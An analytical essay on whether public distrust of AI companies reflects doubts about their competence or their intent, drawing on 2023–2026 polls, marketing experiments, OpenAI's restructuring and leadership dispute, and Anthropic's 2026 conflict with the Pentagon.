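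People can distrust voluntary openness and still strongly want disclosure. In a June 2026 survey, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 89% of US adults supported making companies disclose their safety tests. Asked about the rules that AI companies have proposed for their own industry, 43% said the rules were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% said they were mainly designed to protect the public. Compulsory test results can be good evidence of a developer's competence but are poor evidence of its intent, because a developer that would rather hide them has to publish them too.

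### How to measure both judgments

A better version of the Singapore experiment would ask about each ground for trust separately. The questions can be short. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) uses one question each on whether an author knows the topic, thought about the effect on readers and seems honest, and one on whether the post is trustworthy. Asking four such questions about each of 12 AI companies would require 48 answers per participant, only eight more than the 40 grades that Prissé and colleagues collected from each person.

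Some of the companies would have to be incompetent, and others would have to have bad intentions. For example, one might sell a model that often fails at ordinary tasks, while another might have hidden a known danger to protect its sales. Skill at building models and skill at making them safe should be separate features. Foresight and concern for the public, which the Singapore descriptions combined, should also be separate.

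The levels also need to be comparable. A pilot group could rate each sentence on its own, and the researchers could then choose one about skill that lowers perceived competence by two points and one about motives that lowers perceived benevolence by the same amount. If the sentence about motives still lowered trust more, that would be much better evidence that intent matters more. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* varied the performance of AI systems in one study and their integrity in another, but a direct comparison requires varying both in the same study.

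To test the effect of transparency, participants should read an actual explanation that admits a serious flaw in some versions and contains only good news in others. If, for example, explanations raised perceived honesty by 1.5 points and perceived competence by 0.2, they would be working mainly as evidence of good intent. If the figures were reversed, people would be reasoning that a company able to explain its system must understand it. Varying whether the company or an independent body vouches for the explanation would show how much of the effect depends on taking the company's word.

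Participants can give a company a high grade without taking the risk that trusting it would involve. Someone who grades the open company higher may still choose its more capable rival. Lee and Yang (2026) registered an experiment, *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, in which people choose between AI assistants that differ in provider, capabilities and price. The same method could measure how much capability people would give up, or how much more they would pay, to deal with a developer they think is honest.

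## What polls show about AI companies' abilities and motives

Unlike participants in the Singapore experiment, who graded fictional companies, poll respondents judge real developers. Many have used these developers' products and seen their executives in the news. On 6 May 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked a nationally representative sample of 1,048 US adults whether they agreed with 16 favourable and 16 unfavourable statements about American AI companies. Laughlin reports the share who agreed with each. Eleven of the 32 statements are mainly about either ability or intent.

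| Judgment | Statement about US AI companies | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | They are innovative and their technology is impressive | 24% |
| Ability | Their products help people work more effectively | 24% |
| Ability | Their products keep getting better | 21% |
| Ability | They build useful products for normal people | 21% |
| Good intent | They sincerely want to limit the harm their products might do | 13% |
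| Good intent | They are upfront about limitations and risks | 13% |
| Good intent | Their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy | 12% |
| Bad intent | They dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risks | 33% |
| Bad intent | They collect and misuse personal data | 33% |
| Bad intent | They put profit before the public good | 31% |
| Bad intent | Untrustworthy people run them | 28% |

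Nearly twice as many Americans called AI companies innovative as called them sincere about limiting harm. The 11-point gap is too large to be sampling error, since its margin of error is about 4 points. But only a minority praised the companies' abilities, and three-quarters of Americans did not agree even that the companies are innovative.

Some people who don't agree with a statement simply have no opinion. On intent, the survey gives some idea of how many people hold the opposite view. More than twice as many respondents thought the companies put profit first as thought they sincerely wanted to limit harm. More also viewed the people in charge negatively than positively (28% against 12%), though at least 60% agreed with neither statement about them.

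The survey did not directly measure doubts about the companies' ability. None of its 16 unfavourable statements was that the products work badly or that the engineers can't control them. The nearest were that the companies are moving too fast (31%) and that their products could really end human civilisation (20%), and a person might agree with either because they consider the companies reckless or unskilled. The survey shows that Americans praise the companies' ability more often than their intent, but not which of the two they doubt more often. The statements about ability concern skill at making products, and people who are impressed by a chatbot may still doubt that its maker can keep it safe.

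Morning Consult's published percentages give only a range for the share of adults who called the companies innovative but did not call them sincere. The share was 11% if everyone who called the companies sincere also called them innovative, and 24% if nobody agreed with both statements. A strong halo effect would put it near 11%, but Morning Consult would have to publish how individuals answered both questions to settle this.

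### Trust in named companies

Morning Consult also continuously asks whether people trust particular brands "to do the right thing". The phrase suggests integrity more than competence, since a company that does the right thing presumably wants to. However, a respondent who thinks a company means well but is bad at its job could reasonably answer "not much".

The next table combines "a lot" and "some" as trust, and "not much" and "not at all" as distrust. Net trust is the share of trust minus the share of distrust. The last column leaves out people with no opinion.

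| Brand (March and April 2026) | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust | Trust among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | +23 | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | +21 | 70% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | +9 | 58% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +8 | 65% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | +8 | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 0 | 50% |
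| xAI | 9% | 11% | 80% | −2 | 45% |

(The trust figure for xAI assumes that its shares add up to 100%.)

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI have almost the same net trust, but for different reasons. Most Americans have an opinion of Meta AI, and they are sharply divided. Nearly three-quarters have no opinion of Anthropic, and the rest view it favourably by almost two to one. That ratio might not hold if Anthropic became widely known, because those who can rate it now probably follow AI more closely than other Americans.

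Google, Microsoft and Meta had reputations long before they sold chatbots, and people may largely be rating those. Meta AI is the only brand that most people who don't use AI have an opinion about, which Laughlin attributes to Facebook's prominence. As many people trust Meta AI as trust Gemini, but twice as many distrust it. The poll didn't ask for reasons, but the difference probably has more to do with Meta's past conduct, since it seems unlikely that so many people compared the two products and found Meta's worse.

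Most of these scores are positive, and the average across the tracked brands is about +8. But when Morning Consult asked in the May survey whether AI companies can be trusted to use AI responsibly, the score was −14. Some of the difference may come from the answer options, since someone with only "some" trust in Gemini counts as trusting it. People may also think better of a brand they know than of the industry as a whole. Whether a poll finds that Americans trust AI companies depends a good deal on which question the pollster chose.

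### "Responsible" and "trustworthy"

In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine AI company executives they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that most respondents chose "don't trust" for each executive. The figure was 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, 71% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, 70% for Elon Musk and 69% for Sam Altman of OpenAI. It was about 75% for Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%.

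Amodei's result is hard to interpret because only a few months earlier, 73% of American adults had no opinion of his company, Anthropic. Young adults may know it better, and it was in the news a lot in 2026, but many of those who chose "don't trust" probably knew very little about him. The answer "don't trust" could mean that they thought he was dishonest or incompetent, or only that they were reasonably unwilling to trust a stranger with something important, which is a much weaker judgment.

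Even among people who know the executives well, the word "responsibly" covers both competence and intent, because acting responsibly takes concern for the people who might get hurt and enough skill to foresee how that could happen.

The word "trustworthy" is broader still. On 13 November 2026, YouGov's US poll *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked about the leaders of major AI companies. Respondents could choose the lowest rating because they considered the leaders highly capable but dishonest, or sincere but incompetent. The words "in general" also leave the domain unspecified, although Mayer and colleagues hold that competence is always specific to a domain. A low score gives a company reason to worry, but the company can't tell from it whether to improve its engineering or its conduct.

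YouGov's British poll of 25 September, *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026), came much closer to isolating competence. It asked how much confidence respondents had in companies being "able to control their models" and prevent their use for hacking confidential data. The word "able" makes this a question about competence, but a respondent who thinks the companies would rather not pay for security could still answer "none" without doubting their engineers. A second question could help detect this, such as whether the companies would delay a profitable release to fix a security flaw.

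### Two questions from 2023

The Sentience Institute's 2023 survey asked about both developers' motives and their abilities. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports that 23% of respondents trusted developers to put safety over profits, and 27% trusted them to control "all current and future versions" of an AI.

A shorter summary, also titled *Public opinion on AI safety*, gives the other answers. On safety over profits, 49% said no and 29% were not sure. On control, it reports that 27% were not sure and 26% said no, but the 26% is probably a misprint for 46%, because it leaves a fifth of the sample unaccounted for. Bullock and colleagues, who analysed the same survey, scored "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. Their other averages imply a mean of about 3.4 for control, which matches the mean if 46% said no.

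With that correction, Americans in 2023 doubted developers' ability to keep control of AI almost as often as they doubted that developers put safety first. The Morning Consult survey gives a different impression, with ability rated well above intent. The most likely reason is that Morning Consult asked about making good products, while the other survey asked about keeping control of them.

Both questions also use demanding standards. Someone who admires OpenAI's engineers might still hesitate to say that they will control all future versions of an AI, and a company could care a good deal about safety but put profits first when the two conflict. A difference of a few points between the answers is therefore weak evidence of which quality people thought the companies lacked more.

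It is more useful to know whether the same people gave both answers. Bullock and colleagues combined these two questions and a third about general trust into a score with a reliability of 0.76, which implies that answers to the three questions correlated at roughly 0.5 on average. A correlation of this size could come from two related judgments or from one general opinion, so it doesn't show whether a doubt about control reflects an underlying doubt about motives.

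Part of the correlation probably has nothing to do with AI companies. The combined score correlated at 0.68 with a single question about trust in governments as a part of AI systems. People who trust institutions generally may resemble the generous rater in the earlier example. Amodei gives a similar explanation for the distrust, which The News International quotes him as calling "fundamentally a crisis of trust", with roots in decades of scepticism towards big institutions. The 2023 data fit that explanation, but it is convenient for the head of an AI company and can't explain why Americans trust some AI companies so much more than others.

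The same survey offers slight evidence that people distinguish those who build AI from those who profit from it. Pauketat and colleagues asked how much people trusted different parts of AI systems, and found some trust in the engineers, training data, algorithms and outputs. Trust in companies averaged only 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 7, and trust in governments 3.09. People may think engineers supply the skill and companies supply the motive, or they may just like engineers more than corporations.

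Bullock and colleagues' results also bear on the causal chain account, in which trust in an organisation changes how risky its technology seems. People who trusted AI companies one standard deviation more supported a slowdown in AI development 0.27 standard deviations less. When the analysis accounted for how dangerous people thought AI was, the difference fell to 0.14, and the weaker link between trust and opposition to bans disappeared. Trust in the companies may therefore reduce support for restrictions partly by making AI seem safer. But the survey can't rule out the reverse, that fear of AI makes people distrust the companies developing it.

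### AI companies beside other industries

Few polls ask about ability and intent separately, so comparisons between industries can be useful. If two industries seem about equally skilled but the public rates one much lower, something other than skill probably explains the difference.

GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets* describes an online survey in which more than 30,000 people in 33 markets rated 21 types of company on how well they "fulfill their responsibilities to society" compared with other types. Technology and computer companies ranked in the top five in the United States, Britain, Germany, India and the Netherlands. AI companies ranked much lower than technology companies in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The two ranked closer together in China, and AI companies also did relatively well in Kenya.

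Americans probably don't think the AI industry is far less skilled at computing than the technology industry, since several leading AI developers are technology companies. The gap could come from suspicion of the AI industry's motives, doubts about its ability to make AI safe, or an expectation that AI will do damage regardless of who makes it. GlobeScan suggests that people are asking about consequences, safeguards and accountability. This is plausible, but respondents weren't asked for their reasons. "Fulfill" is ambiguous in the same way as "responsibly", because a company can fail in a duty through inability or indifference. These results are also rankings, so a low place doesn't necessarily mean a bad rating.

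Morning Consult's May survey found the opposite order, with AI companies scoring −14 on using AI responsibly and large technology companies −18. Perhaps people give AI companies some credit for knowing their own technology, but the four-point gap may be too small to support that explanation.

American and British polls both rate AI companies poorly, though tobacco companies do worse. Among the 198 brand categories that Morning Consult tracks in the United States, AI has the tenth-highest average distrust among people who know the brands, and tobacco has the highest. In Britain, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people are not fans of the big AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Hardly anybody doubts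 that tobacco companies know how to make cigarettes, so an industry can be very unpopular and still have an excellent reputation for competence. Better products alone would do little to improve such an industry's standing.

### When the products improve

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) offers rough evidence that distrust of AI companies does not come mainly from doubts about ability, because trust fell even as opinions of the technology's performance improved. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who think AI performs worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI is about as good as people at these tasks, rather than better. The share who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among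 adults under 30.

Opinions of the technology and trust in businesses both improved from 2023 to 2026, although trust in businesses rose only somewhat. Trust fell over a different period from the one in which opinions of the technology improved, so the two changes don't show that people came to think better of the technology and worse of the companies. The trust question also covered every business that uses AI, such as a bank with a chatbot, not only the companies that build it.

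Morning Consult's figures on trust in AI brands show a similar turn. The share of Americans who said they used chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in ten AI brands also rose until October 2025, when it peaked at about 12, but it fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Use kept growing during the decline, so people evidently found the products good enough to keep using. Laughlin notes that the decline coincided with news of layoffs that companies attributed to AI, mental health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes. Layoffs don't suggest technical incompetence, but a chatbot that harms a vulnerable user could be a sign of either incompetence or indifference. The timing is therefore only limited evidence of whether people changed their minds about the companies' competence or their benevolence.

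Some of the fall might reflect growing worry about AI itself, but polls differ on whether that worry grew. Gallup found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up only slightly from 50% the year before. The big increase in Pew's series came earlier, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023.

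### Countries, incomes and parties

ChatGPT is much the same product everywhere, but trust in it varies widely between countries. Morning Consult's net trust figures range from 80.4 in Nigeria and 72.5 in India to 18.0 in the United States and 3.0 in Canada. A chatbot may work less well in some languages, but that can't explain why Nigerians trust ChatGPT so much more than Canadians do. Over the year to April 2026, net trust rose by 9.9 points in India and 8.2 in Brazil, and fell by 6.5 in Australia and 1.4 in the United States. Changes in the quality of OpenAI's models can't explain these opposite trends, since the models did not get better for Indians while getting worse for Australians.

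Differences in perceived competence therefore probably don't explain most of the variation. People in different countries may instead differ in how they judge the companies' intent, how much they hope for from AI, or how generously they answer any question about a brand. Laughlin's figures don't quite support his claim that distrust is almost entirely confined to rich English-speaking countries, because Sweden (10.5) and the Netherlands (10.0) score lower than Britain (11.2) and the United States.

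In the United States, trust in AI companies differs widely by income. Net trust in them to use AI responsibly was +11 among people earning at least $100,000 and −22 among those earning under $50,000. One possible reason is that better-paid people expect to benefit from AI companies' success. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. A more capable AI company is a bigger threat to somebody who fears losing work, as in the low-b case of the formula in the first section. The polls don't show whether poorer Americans actually reason like this or simply trust large institutions less.

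Party differences have also widened. Average net trust in AI brands fell among Democrats from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while it stayed near 18 among Republicans. Both parties' supporters had access to the same chatbots, so a change in the products is unlikely to have caused this. But on Gallup's question about businesses, trust fell most among Republicans, from 41% to 35%, though they remained the most trusting group.

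None of these breakdowns covers ability and intent separately. The best evidence on who distinguishes the two comes from an older survey in which 1,506 Americans rated AI systems, rather than the companies behind them. Respondents rated the systems' abilities higher than their benevolence in education, healthcare and the creative arts. People who knew more about AI and were more comfortable with technology thought the systems more capable in all three fields. They also thought them more benevolent in healthcare and the creative arts, but not in education. If opinions of companies work the same way, teaching people about AI should raise their opinion of a developer's skill more reliably than their opinion of its motives.

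## OpenAI's change of corporate form and the dispute over its chief executive's candour

OpenAI already had the world's best-known chatbot when its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Few people questioned his competence or the company's. The disputes over his dismissal and, later, over the company's legal form were about honesty and purpose, so OpenAI is a useful case of what happens when people mainly dispute a developer's intent.

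### The charity, the dismissal and the lawsuit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board kept control. According to The Fletcher School, Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, without getting a seat on that board. Microsoft's share of the profits was capped at 100 times its initial investment.

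The cap on investors' returns was a small sacrifice, since it would have let Microsoft take $100 billion on the first $1 billion it invested. The board's power was a better sign of good intent, because most directors were independent and held no shares, and the board could overrule people who stood to gain from selling products.

On 17 November 2023 the directors used that power to dismiss Altman. OpenAI (2023) said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in doing their job, but gave no example. The company also thanked him for his many contributions and mentioned its dramatic growth, so the charge was against his integrity, not his ability. Fortune (2023) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned within hours, apparently in solidarity. Altman returned within days. In March 2024 OpenAI said that the law firm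 WilmerHale had reviewed the dismissal, attributed it to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

Outsiders could not check either account. Anyone who believed the board also had reason to doubt Altman's candour with the public, which sees far less of a company than its directors do. But even people who believed Altman learned that the directors could not enforce their decision to remove him. The board's power was therefore already a weaker sign of good intent than it had seemed, almost two years before OpenAI changed its legal form.

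In late 2024 investors put in another $6.6 billion, which would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business. That December OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A group of lawyers, nonprofit representatives and former employees objected in an open letter, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They argued that although OpenAI was trying to build AGI, "building AGI is not its mission", because the charity existed to ensure that AGI benefited people. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control (O'Brien and Beaty, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, 2025).

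The final arrangement, of 28 October 2025, was a compromise. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit foundation received a stake worth $130 billion. Critics at Not for Private Gain reckon that the mission still comes before profit only in decisions about safety and security. OpenAI argued that the mission needs capital and that the foundation keeps something very valuable. One critic quoted by Common Dreams said the deal would help entrench "unaccountable leadership".

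Elon Musk had meanwhile taken the matter to court. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years and later founded a rival, xAI. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he accused Altman and his top deputy of turning to moneymaking behind his back. Semafor reports that Musk said Altman "stole a charity", while OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "a case of sour grapes". They also called it a tactic to slow down a competitor, which Musk denied. Ruwitch (2026) reported that Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid into OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, Altman and Brockman dismissed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

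On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, including one against Microsoft. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the jury therefore never considered whether OpenAI's founders had misused his donations or broken promises to him. Participants in the experiments on the accountant Ballou learned from a ruling whether she was guilty. OpenAI's victory gives the public very little evidence about whether Musk's accusations were true, because his claims were dismissed as late.

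### Kind nonprofits and capable companies

The labels "nonprofit" and "for-profit" may affect opinions even when people know nothing else about an organisation. Aaker, Vohs and Mogilner (2010), in *Nonprofits Are Seen as Warm and For-Profits as Competent*, tested this with a laptop bag sold by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The 127 participants, recruited at Stanford University, all saw the same bag and description, but the address at the top of the questionnaire was mozilla.org for half of them and mozilla.com for the other half. On seven-point scales, the .org group rated Mozilla higher for warmth (warm, kind, generous), at 4.22 against 3.64, and the .com group rated it higher for competence (competent, effective, efficient), at 5.64 against 5.29.

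Another 123 people saw an advertisement that called Mozilla either a nonprofit or a for-profit organisation, and the differences were similar (0.44 for warmth and 0.36 for competence). The competence differences were only just statistically significant in both studies.

Aaker and colleagues then asked whether the labels affect sales, and whether a nonprofit can overcome the handicap. In one experiment, 125 people considered laptop bags from an online shop, World of Good, with praise from either the *Wall Street Journal* or the *Detroit Free Press*, which a pilot group had found much less credible. In another, a national sample of 154 people considered gDitty, a device that tracks physical activity. Half had first seen an advertisement for money magazines in a task presented as unrelated, because earlier research had linked reminders of money with feelings of competence.

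| Product and cue | Competence, nonprofit | Competence, for-profit | Willing to buy, nonprofit | Willing to buy, for-profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bags, *Detroit Free Press* | 4.44 | 5.29 | 4.08 | 4.96 |
| Bags, *Wall Street Journal* | 5.04 | 4.69 | 4.75 | 3.92 |
| Tracker, no money advertisement | 3.91 | 5.03 | 3.17 | 4.78 |
| Tracker, money advertisement | 4.92 | 4.48 | 4.33 | 4.12 |

Without a strong cue, people were more willing to buy from the for-profit seller, and its higher perceived competence statistically accounted for much of the difference. Both the better endorsement and the money advertisement closed the gap in perceived competence. The advertisement also closed the gap in willingness to buy, while the endorsement reversed it.

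Aaker and colleagues explain this as the nonprofit gaining credibility, but that accounts for only half of the result with the bags. Praise from the *Wall Street Journal* raised the nonprofit's competence rating by 0.60 points and lowered the for-profit's by the same amount. It is hard to see why a good review in a respected newspaper should make a company look less able, and with about 30 people in each group, some of this could be chance. The money result is also doubtful. Other researchers failed to replicate several related effects of reminding people of money, a failure that Vohs, in *Money Priming Can Change People's Thoughts, Feelings, Motivations, and Behaviors*, attributes to differences between the studies.

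A month later, Aaker and colleagues asked the bag shoppers whether they had visited the shop's website. Among those who had seen the nonprofit version, 27% of the people shown the stronger endorsement had visited it, compared with none of those shown the weaker one. But only about half of the shoppers replied, so the 27% was probably three or four people.

### What the new label could have changed at OpenAI

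There are several reasons to expect that OpenAI's restructuring affected people's view of the company differently from the change of web address in the Mozilla study. The same effect would have made OpenAI seem about a third of a point more competent and half a point less warm.

Many people may never have thought of OpenAI as a nonprofit. Even participants who saw mozilla.org agreed more strongly that Mozilla was for-profit (4.95 out of 7) than that it was a nonprofit (2.94), and OpenAI sold subscriptions from a .com address. News about OpenAI's legal form was also confusing. In May 2025 the headlines were that the nonprofit would keep control, but five months later *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* described the result as a completed transition from nonprofit to for-profit.

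Public judgements of OpenAI's competence probably would not have changed much in any case. A label is most useful to people who know nothing else about an organisation, but by 2025 a great many people had tried ChatGPT, and a change in the company's legal form gave them no reason to think the chatbot wrote better.

The effect on perceived intent could be larger than in the experiments, at least among people who followed the dispute. Mozilla.com had not given anything up, but OpenAI had asked for support as a charity and then loosened the charity's control. People who regard that as a broken promise will think less of OpenAI's integrity, which ratings of "warm", "kind" and "generous" don't measure, though those who accept that the mission needed the money may see no breach.

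### Polls on the company and on Altman

Good polls on the restructuring are hard to find. Echo Group (2026) surveyed 137 Americans during the Musk trial and asked for their main concern about the control of profit motives in AI. The most common answer was companies putting profits over safety (45%), followed by too much power in a few hands (35%). The sample was small, and the listed concerns did not include incompetence. In HackerNoon's *Should OpenAI Be Allowed to Become a For-Profit Company?*, 33% of 505 voters said yes and 24% said no, but the voters were self-selected readers of a technology site.

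In the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, taken at the end of November 2023, 59% of 1,238 registered voters thought the "leadership chaos" at OpenAI increased the need for regulation, and 13% thought it reduced the need. The institute, which campaigns for regulation, chose the word "chaos". The word could suggest either dishonesty or bad management, so the answers don't show which of the two worried people.

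The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of May 2024 came closer to separating ability from intent. It showed 1,089 voters demonstrations of a new OpenAI model, GPT-4o. They also learned that OpenAI had disbanded its long-term safety team, whose departing head said that the team had lacked resources and that the company had put new products first. After the demonstrations, 40% of voters were more impressed than they had expected to be, and 38% were less impressed. The news about the safety team made 47% think less favourably of OpenAI and 9% more favourably, while 44% said it made no difference. Evidence about the company's priorities therefore lowered opinions of it, presumably including those of some voters who had just been impressed by its product.

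By the end, 52% of respondents had an unfavourable opinion of OpenAI, whereas 54% had a favourable opinion of Microsoft and 61% of Google. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI because respondents had just read bad news about it but not about the other two. There was also no group that saw only the demonstrations, so we can't tell how much of the 52% was due to the news.

Altman is less popular than OpenAI. In YouGov's undated trackers, *OpenAI* and *Sam Altman*, 35% of Americans like OpenAI and 19% dislike it, while 16% like Altman and 26% dislike him. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) gives similar figures for Altman from the week before Musk arrived at court, with 18% favourable, 28% unfavourable and 31% who did not know him. This fits the idea that people admire a product while doubting the person in charge. But neither pollster asked about candour, and people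 may dislike Altman for other reasons, such as the jobs AI might replace.

### Sixty-eighth place, twice

Every year the Harris Poll ranks the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in America. OpenAI came 68th in 2024, with a score of 71.8, and 68th again in 2026. People rated the companies at the start of 2024 and in February and March 2026. The restructuring happened between the two surveys, which both took place after the dismissal and before the trial.

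There may be one earlier measurement. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) reports that OpenAI's score had fallen by 5.8 points in a year, one of the biggest drops on the list, and mentions the boardroom fight. But Axios' *X vs. Nvidia*, about the same poll, says that OpenAI first appeared on the list that year. If the drop is real, it may reflect the dismissal or anything else that happened to the company in its first full year of fame.

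The restructuring could have changed how the public judged OpenAI without changing its rank, because the score combines several judgments. If, to use invented numbers, OpenAI scored 80 for competence and 64 for intent in 2024, and 84 and 60 in 2026, the average would be 72 both times, even though the label had raised one score and lowered the other, as Aaker and colleagues would predict. The Harris Poll collects separate ratings. In 2024, according to Axios' *Tesla's once-stellar reputation is running out of juice* (2024), Tesla ranked 32nd for products and services but in the 70s or lower for character, trust and ethics. Such ratings for OpenAI, if published separately, would be far more useful than its overall rank.

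The Harris Poll also changed its model in between, dropping growth and innovation, which are closer to competence, and values and good causes, which are closer to intent (Axios, 2026). Company scores changed by only 0.1 points on average as a result, though any one company's score could have changed more.

Axios reports that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by 2026. If the two parties had equal weight and the overall score stayed the same, the score would have risen about 5.5 points among Republicans and fallen by as much among Democrats. Both groups saw the same restructuring, so politics is a more likely cause of the split.

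Corporate form also explains little about how companies rank. Microsoft, an ordinary for-profit company, came 18th in 2024, when a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI. Anthropic, also a for-profit company, came 15th in 2026.

### Using ChatGPT without trusting OpenAI

People kept using chatbots throughout these events. In June 2026 Pew Research Center reported that about half of US adults use them, and about a quarter do so daily. The share who use them was well above its level in the summer of 2024, although a change in the question makes the exact growth uncertain. American AI users still preferred ChatGPT to other brands, according to YouGov's *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026). But more of the adults in Pew's survey expected AI to affect them badly than well.

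YouGov's British figures, published after the trial, show the same split for ChatGPT itself. The scores cover only people who have heard of the brand, and a negative score is unfavourable.

| Measure (Britain, 2026) | ChatGPT | AI brands on average |
|---|---|---|
| General impression | 10.7 | −3.6 |
| Would recommend | 10.1 | −6.0 |
| Accuracy | −4.5 | −9.9 |
| Trust | −36.7 | −39.9 |

The British like ChatGPT and would recommend it, but they trust it very little. Other AI brands do slightly worse, so most of the distrust must come from something the brands share rather than from the dispute over Altman or the restructuring. ChatGPT's accuracy score in Britain is also below zero, which suggests that the public there has doubts about its competence too. Americans rate its accuracy more favourably, at 15.6 against an average of 5.9, but the YouGov article with those figures gives no score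 for trust.

People can reasonably use a product whose maker they distrust. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe needs a decent recipe and risks little if OpenAI cares only about money. Switching to another chatbot would not help much if its maker seems no more trustworthy. In the laptop bag experiment, willingness to buy rose with the seller's perceived competence (coefficient 0.40) and hardly at all with its perceived warmth (0.08, not significant). A company could therefore lose much of its reputation for benevolence without losing customers. Aaker and colleagues expect warmth to matter more where customers depend heavily on the seller, as in hospitals, so a chatbot maker's reputation for benevolence may matter more as people bring it more serious problems.

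The growing use of OpenAI's products is therefore poor evidence that the public believes in its good intentions. Its trust scores are low, but that is weak evidence that the restructuring lowered them. Morning Consult found that net trust in ChatGPT fell slightly in the United States and rose considerably in India over a year that included the restructuring, so a large worldwide loss of trust is unlikely. The finding doesn't show whether Americans changed their minds about OpenAI's honesty, its skill or neither.

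YouGov's measures could help show whether the restructuring reduced trust in OpenAI if it published the same British scores for the months before October 2025. In 2026 ChatGPT was 5.4 points ahead of the average AI brand on accuracy and 3.2 ahead on trust. If it had been, for example, 12 points ahead on trust before the restructuring and the same 5.4 ahead on accuracy, OpenAI would have lost trust relative to its rivals, and doubts about its product would not explain the loss. Even then, other news about OpenAI from those months could have caused it.

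## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms in 2026

Four months after OpenAI loosened its charity's control over the business, its rival Anthropic lost a military contract worth up to $200 million because it would not drop two limits on the use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused publicly and after a warning about the penalty, so the dispute is useful for studying how people react when an AI developer loses money by keeping to a principle.

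### The contract, the ban and the lawsuits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

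On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

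OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists red lines against using its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", and it ruled out autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI argued that its protections were easier to enforce than Anthropic's because its models would run only on cloud servers, with OpenAI's safety software and security-cleared staff. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply-chain risk.

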